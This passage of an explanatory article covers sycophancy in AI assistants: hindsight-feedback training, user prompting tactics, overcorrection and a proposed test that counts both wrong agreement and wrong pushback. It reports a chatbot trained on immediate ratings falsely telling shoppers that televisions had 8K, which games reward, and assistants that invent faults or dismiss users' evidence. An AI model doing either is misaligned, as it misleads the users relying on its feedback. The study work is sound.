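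The order in which the classroom teachers worked may be more useful to copy. They finished their criticism before anyone attached a note, so the encouragement couldn't soften it. An assistant could likewise list the errors first, then write the reply, then check that the reply still mentions every serious error. None of these experiments tested this procedure.

### Ratings that wait for the consequences

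Improvements in how an assistant gives feedback will not last long if training keeps rewarding flattery. Developers could penalize agreement in the reward, or collect and balance preference labels more carefully. *RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, changes the timing of the evaluator's judgment.

With ordinary feedback, an evaluator judges a reply by the benefit she expects from it. The reply itself can raise that expectation, so an assistant can earn a high rating by making her too optimistic. Hindsight feedback adds two steps before the rating:

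1. A simulated user reads the reply and acts on it, for example by buying a television.
2. A world model, which is a language model used to predict outcomes, works out what happens next.
3. The evaluator sees the outcome and then compares the two services.

The world model can make its prediction without reading what the assistant told the user. The assistant can't improve the prediction by exaggerating, even if the prediction is wrong, so training doesn't reward exaggeration.

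In the researchers' shopping experiment, 200 people each used one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. A model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while one trained with hindsight said that none did.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
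|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Actual benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. So people who used the first chatbot would, on average, have done better to buy nothing.

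Even at the start, the more honest chatbot's approval was only 0.05 points lower, with a margin of error of about 0.28 points at 100 people per version. This is encouraging, but the entrepreneur would have her pride at stake when hearing about her own mistake, unlike a shopper who learns that a television lacks a feature.

The feedback used in training came from a larger language model playing the shopper, so the method hasn't been tried with hindsight feedback from real people. The training reduced general sycophancy only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 on a separate benchmark where lower is better.

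Hindsight would work for the baking plan if the world model included the courier's charge for each delivery. With 100 subscribers, the evaluator would see a loss of $800 in the first month and mark down the reply that had approved the plan. But if the world model contained the entrepreneur's mistake, it would show a profit of $1,900, and the evaluator would favor the flattering reply. Hindsight is even harder to apply to a family quarrel, because there may be no outcome that shows who was right.

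### What users can do themselves

Users can invite disagreement without waiting for better training. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with users who seemed very open to disagreement less than half as often as with users who seemed resistant. The two kinds of user sent different messages, so openness may not explain the whole gap. *SyPS* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving a model the same situation with either a neutral request, a plea for reassurance, or wording meant to discourage sycophancy.

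A user who presents her work as someone else's avoids hinting that she has a stake in it. The nearest measured result comes from changing the model's point of view instead. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models and found that having them adopt a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8%. That best case came from a debate, so it doesn't predict the effect on feedback about a business plan. If the user says the plan is a friend's, the assistant also won't know that she is about to resign and spend her own savings. She could instead say that the plan is hers and leave out how proud she is of it.

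Turning a claim into a question also gives the assistant less to agree with. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, both the original and the warm models made more errors when users included a false belief with their question. Asking "What would I earn per subscriber?" is therefore safer than saying "I earn $19 per subscriber".

When the entrepreneur asks "It's $19, right?", she tells the assistant which answer she hopes for. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines how endings like "right?" affect sycophancy in 106 models. Even an open question can contain an assumption. Cheng and colleagues give the example "How do I approach my difficult coworker?", which encourages the model to accept that the coworker is difficult. The entrepreneur's question about how to reach 1,000 subscribers also contains an assumption. She would learn more by asking for a list of every monthly cost for one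 subscriber.

Finally, users can choose a critical mode or write instructions asking for criticism. Naveed and Fain tested an objective persona that matched the user's stated view 54.8% of the time on one set of opinion questions, close to the neutral 50%. People rated that persona lower than the default, but the researchers had assigned them to it at random. People who choose a blunt assistant may well mind the bluntness less.

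It isn't clear how many people do any of this. Noshin and colleagues studied forum posts about custom instructions, but those posts came from enthusiasts, so they don't show what share of users write such instructions. Users also have to suspect flattery before they try to prevent it, and many of Bo's students did not suspect it. People who resist disagreement get the most inappropriate agreement and are probably the least likely to ask for criticism.

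### When an assistant disagrees too much

A user who asks for harsh criticism also hints at what they want to hear, so an assistant that tries to please them may invent faults in a sound plan.

Instructions against sycophancy can also go too far. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tests two of them in conversations where the user keeps pushing back. One tells the model to be sceptical of what the user says and "Evaluate based on your own knowledge." A model that followed this literally would ignore a courier contract from the user showing that $9 covers all four deliveries.

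There is evidence of a similar problem inside the models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. Removing them reduced sycophancy and preserved most other abilities, but it also made the models less responsive to new information in the prompt, including corrections from reliable sources. Giving way to a user and learning from evidence seem to depend partly on the same weights. Before the change, when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, the models sided with the source more often.

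The slight rise in "wet blanket" replies from Claude Sonnet 5 was a milder form of overcorrection.

Many sycophancy tests can't detect this kind of failure. In the warmth study, Ibrahim and colleagues added only incorrect beliefs to their questions, so a model that rejected every belief a user stated would have lost no marks for it. The pressure test used by Naveed and Fain has a similar gap, because the simulated user argues against the model's first answer and a model usually scores better by sticking to that answer.

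### A test with two kinds of error

A fairer test would include users who are right. Besides inappropriate agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues define a separate error, inappropriate pushback, which is a strong challenge to a valid claim. A tester can turn these into two rates:

inappropriate agreement = flawed claims left unchallenged / all flawed claims

inappropriate pushback = valid claims strongly challenged / all valid claims

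The test messages should come in pairs. In one, the entrepreneur counts only one delivery. In the other, she counts all four, charges $87 and correctly reports a profit of $19. She is equally proud of her work in both. After the assistant's first reply, she either insists that she is right or gives new evidence, and the assistant should change its position only if she gives new evidence.

Invented figures show why the two rates need to stay separate.

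| Assistant | Inappropriate agreement | Inappropriate pushback | Errors overall if 80% of claims are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |
| Contrarian | 5% | 27% | 22.6% |
| Discerning | 8% | 6% | 6.4% |

The contrarian assistant would score best on a test that measured only sycophancy, although it makes about three times as many errors as the agreeable one. A simple average of the two rates would give both assistants 16%. The last column depends on how often users are right, which varies by subject, and it counts both errors as equally serious. For someone about to resign, approval of a bad plan could do far more harm than needless doubt about a good one.

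Testers should report user approval alongside these rates, using ratings from people who brought the claims themselves. These users should rate the reply immediately and again after seeing the correct answer, and the tester should report the ratings separately for users who were right and users who were wrong. Low ratings from users who were right are a fair complaint. If only users who were wrong give low ratings, the drop is closer to a measure of how much honesty itself lowers approval. The live chat experiment on quarrels could not separate the two groups because its critical chatbot condemned everyone.

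The test would still miss some bad feedback, such as a mild but needless objection or a gloomy tone, because it counts only strong challenges as inappropriate pushback.

### A better reply to the baking plan

An honest reply to the entrepreneur can put the error first, where advice on marketing or fonts won't hide it. It can give her credit for the sum she got right, offer ways to repair the plan and say what evidence would change the verdict. It shouldn't call her talented or promise that the business will succeed, since nothing in the plan supports either. No experiment has tested this exact wording:

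> "I'd hold off on resigning based on these figures, because you'd lose $8 a month on every subscriber. You've budgeted for one delivery a month, but you're sending four boxes. Four deliveries at $9 cost $36, and contents and packaging cost $32, so you'd spend $68 to earn $60. You correctly multiplied the contents and packaging by four, and the delivery cost needs the same change. I know you've put months into this, and I can see two ways to fix it. You could send all four boxes in one parcel, which would make the $19 you planned if the courier still charged $9. A bigger parcel may cost more, so I'd get a quote first. Or you could keep four deliveries and charge $87, which would also leave you $19, though I can't tell from the plan whether customers would pay that. If your courier contract already covers four deliveries for $9, I'll correct this once you show me. Whether to leave your job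 is your decision, but I think you should have the right delivery cost when you make it."
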